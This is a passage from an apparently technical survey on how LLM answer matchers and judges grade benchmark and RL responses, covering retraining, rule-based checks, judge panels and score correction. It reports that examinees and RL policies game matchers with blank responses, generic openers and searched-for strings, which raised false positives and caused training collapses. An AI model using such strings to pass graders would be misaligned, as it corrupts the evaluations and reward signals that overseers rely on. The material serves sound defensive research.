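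Leaving garbled answers out of the score gives examinees an incentive to garble an answer whenever they are unsure. Khatore and colleagues' suggestion that matchers refuse to score conflicting answers has the same problem unless a refusal counts as zero. But counting every format error as wrong penalises examinees that know the answer, and Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points. A second pass is a reasonable compromise, provided evaluators report how often they needed it.

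### Retraining on responses without an answer

Zhao and colleagues retrained matchers to reject content-free responses. They started with the 160,000 graded responses used to train Multi-sub RM, sampled 20,000 of them, and had GPT-4o mini write a new step-by-step solution for each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, usually something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the sets A and B", and labelled it incorrect. None of these sentences matched any of the ten strings in their test. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples and called the resulting models Master-RMs.

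| Matcher | Content-free responses accepted, average | Highest rate for any one response | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B), original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM 7B, all 180,000 examples | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM 32B, all 180,000 examples | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement appeared before Zhao and colleagues added any first sentences. Fine-tuning on ordinary graded responses came with a drop from 12.6% to 1.1%, although part of that may be due to the different prompt Multi-sub RM used. Adding the first sentences removed most of what remained. It also helped with responses that weren't sentences. On NaturalReasoning, acceptance of a blank response fell from 11.5% for Multi-sub RM to 0.1% for the smaller Master-RM. Agreement with people hardly changed, so the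 new matcher wasn't simply rejecting everything.

The added examples train the matcher to mark a response as wrong if it stops before giving an answer. They don't include lists, hedges or vague wrong answers, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test the Master-RMs on those. Adversarial training helped ACTA, the medical exam grader, resist some of the strategies left out of its training data but not all of them, so the Master-RMs' training may not protect them against these untested responses either.

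The survey also reports that Zhao and colleagues tested their matchers only on fixed responses, but another study it covers tested a retrained judge during reinforcement learning. The researchers searched for short strings that fooled the judge, fine-tuned it to reject them, and trained policies against it. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Retraining can therefore protect a training run while leaving weaknesses that someone could find by searching, so developers should repeat the search after each round of retraining.

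Fine-tuning can also tie a matcher to one prompt. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes a matcher that can label a response invalid as well as correct or incorrect. Training it on examples built from earlier errors raised its accuracy by 2.4 points. It also worked with VerifyBench's unfamiliar prompt, whereas xVerify and a fine-tuned Tencent model completely failed to follow the instructions. Anyone who adds a commitment rule to a fine-tuned matcher's prompt should check that the matcher follows it.

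### Checking by rule first

A program can check many mathematics answers without a language model. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, meaning that at least 99% of the responses they accepted were correct. Their average recall, the share of correct responses they accepted (1 − FNR), was 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

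If 60 of 100 responses are correct, a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.86 mean that the checker accepts on average 51.6 correct responses and about 0.5 incorrect ones, a false positive rate of about 1.3%. It rejects correct responses much more often (14% of them), for example when the response is "180 minutes" and the reference is "3 hours". Recall was also lower for stronger models that reason at length, so a rule-based checker can underestimate those models more than others.

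The quality of the rules varies too. In one audit in the survey, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were rewritten but mathematically identical. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

The two methods can also run in sequence. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, a response went to the matcher only if the rules rejected it. On fixed responses, this raised recall by about 3 points over rules alone and kept precision above 98%. It also lengthened training by 25.7%. However, the responses that reach the matcher are the difficult ones. Even General-Verifier, the best of the ten matchers Huang and colleagues compared on these responses, was wrong on a tenth of the answers it accepted.

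This arrangement does not stop content-free responses, because they fail the rules and go on to the matcher, as the braces and gibberish did in those training runs.

To prevent gaming, the rules must be able to overrule the matcher. *SimpleQA Verified* gives a range for about half of its numerical answers, roughly 1% either side of the reference for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, and requires an exact match for most of the others. It leaves the comparison to the matcher, but a program could require exactly one number and check that it equals the reference or lies in the range. This would reject openers and lists of numbers even if the matcher accepted them. It would also reject "eight thousand" unless the program could read number words. Requiring full marks from both the rules and the matcher would be too strict on general science, where the rules alone reject about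 half of the correct answers.

### Panels of matchers

Taking a majority vote among several matchers should help if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is approximately

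effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve.

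Answer matching may be more favourable to panels, because the judges in this test were wrong about a third of the time on pairs that people also disagreed about. Content-free responses could be more favourable still, since matchers often have different weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues' figures allow a rough check for a panel of GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 4:

| Response | GPT-4o accepts | GPT-o1 accepts | Claude 4 accepts | Most the majority could accept |
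|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, on AIME | 3.9% | 0.4% | 56.2% | 4.3% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step.", on GSM8K | 53.6% | 37.3% | 6.4% | 43.7% |

The panel accepts a response when at least two of its three models do. On AIME, at least one of those two must be GPT-4o or GPT-o1, so the panel accepts a blank at most 3.9% + 0.4% = 4.3% of the time, however correlated the errors are. On GSM8K, two of the three models often accept the opener. The majority would accept it about 23% of the time if their errors were independent, and up to 43.7% if they were correlated. A panel therefore protects well against a weakness only if most of its members don't have it.

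Asking the same model several times helps even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 judge in a preference test without references. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482. *The FACTS Leaderboard* averages three verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct errors the model makes consistently. Three verdicts also cost three times as much as one, and the money may be better spent on human grading.

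### Correcting the score

If the matcher's error rates are known, solving the expected-score formula for accuracy gives an estimate of the true value:

**true accuracy = (score − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).**

With the rates from the earlier example (FPR 0.10, FNR 0.05), a score of 0.44 corrects to 0.34 / 0.85 = 0.40. The examinee that gamed the matcher raised its own FPR to 0.25 and scored 0.53. Correcting that score with the earlier rates gives 0.43 / 0.85 = 0.51, while using the examinee's own FPR gives the right value, 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40. The correction removes the benefit of gaming only if people have graded a sample of that examinee's responses.

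*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this problem also arises without deliberate gaming. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro and calculated J, which is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate, for each judge and examinee. On biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.094 for Gemma's responses and 0.382 for Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates could reverse which model appeared better and give a confidence interval that wrongly excluded the true ordering. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one examinee and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

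These judges were far less accurate than a good matcher. In an earlier audit, Qwen2.5-7B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.987 on ordinary responses, which corresponds to a J of 0.974. Any mismatch in the error rates is divided by J, so it matters much less when J is near 1. But gaming lowers J for the examinee that does it, and a J measured on ordinary responses won't reflect that drop.

The correction also makes the estimate less certain, because people can grade only a limited sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the benchmark and the human-graded sample. A standard approximation for the variance is

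[score × (1 − score) / n + (1 − a)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ + a² × FNR × (1 − FNR) / m₁] / J²,

where a is the estimated accuracy, n the number of benchmark questions, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of incorrect and correct responses in the graded sample. For 1,000 questions and the rates in the example, the raw score of 0.44 has a 95% margin of about 3.1 points. With 200 graded responses (120 incorrect and 80 correct), the corrected score of 0.40 has a margin of about 5.7 points. Grading 1,000 responses reduces it to about 4.1. A small lead between two examinees can easily disappear within these margins.

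Fiedler also tested PPI++, which starts from the human grades instead of the error rates. It takes the share of the graded sample that people marked correct and adds the matcher's average on the benchmark minus its average on that sample. A weight reduces this adjustment if the matcher is unreliable. Suppose people mark 40% of the gaming examinee's sample correct and the matcher accepts 53% of both the sample and the benchmark. The difference is zero, so the estimate stays at 40%. The method requires separate grading for each examinee, which gaming makes necessary. In Fiedler's simulations, it was more stable than the formula above when J was low.

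Separate grading is feasible for many benchmarks. Chandak and colleagues' annotators took about a minute per response on MMLU-Pro. At that rate, grading 200 responses takes a little over three hours, and grading 200 from each of 17 examinees takes about 57 hours. Developers could reduce this time by first comparing error rates on a few examinees, but Fiedler warns that finding no clear difference doesn't prove that the rates are the same.

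### What to report

An evaluation that uses a matcher should publish enough for others to repeat the grading and judge how far to trust it.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Matcher | Exact model version, temperature and any fine-tuning |
| Prompt | Full text, including the rule for several answers, and whether the matcher sees the whole response |
| Scale | Binary, three verdicts or continuous, and how refusals and unreadable responses affect the score |
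| Error rates | FPR and FNR for each examinee on a human-graded sample, with the sample size and confidence intervals |
| Manipulated responses | Acceptance rate for each kind of manipulation, and the highest rate for any single string |
| Training, if the matcher supplies the reward | Both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end, and the results of repeated runs |

Small omissions in logging can make a result impossible to interpret. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and in one pairing accuracy rose by 0.317. But when the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for response A. It didn't log how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the debate. The same could happen with a matcher that counts unreadable verdicts as 0 or 1 without logging them.

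The test on manipulated responses is the item most often missing, but it is one of the easiest to run because content-free strings, such as a single colon, need no human grading. Developers can pair each question with a set of these strings. They can also take responses that people have already marked wrong and repeat them, add a second candidate answer or make them vaguer. Human graders need to check only the changes that might have made an answer correct. If a matcher accepts a string on none of 300 questions, its true acceptance rate for that string on similar questions is probably below 1%, since the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. This limit doesn't apply to other strings, so a report should list the strings tested.
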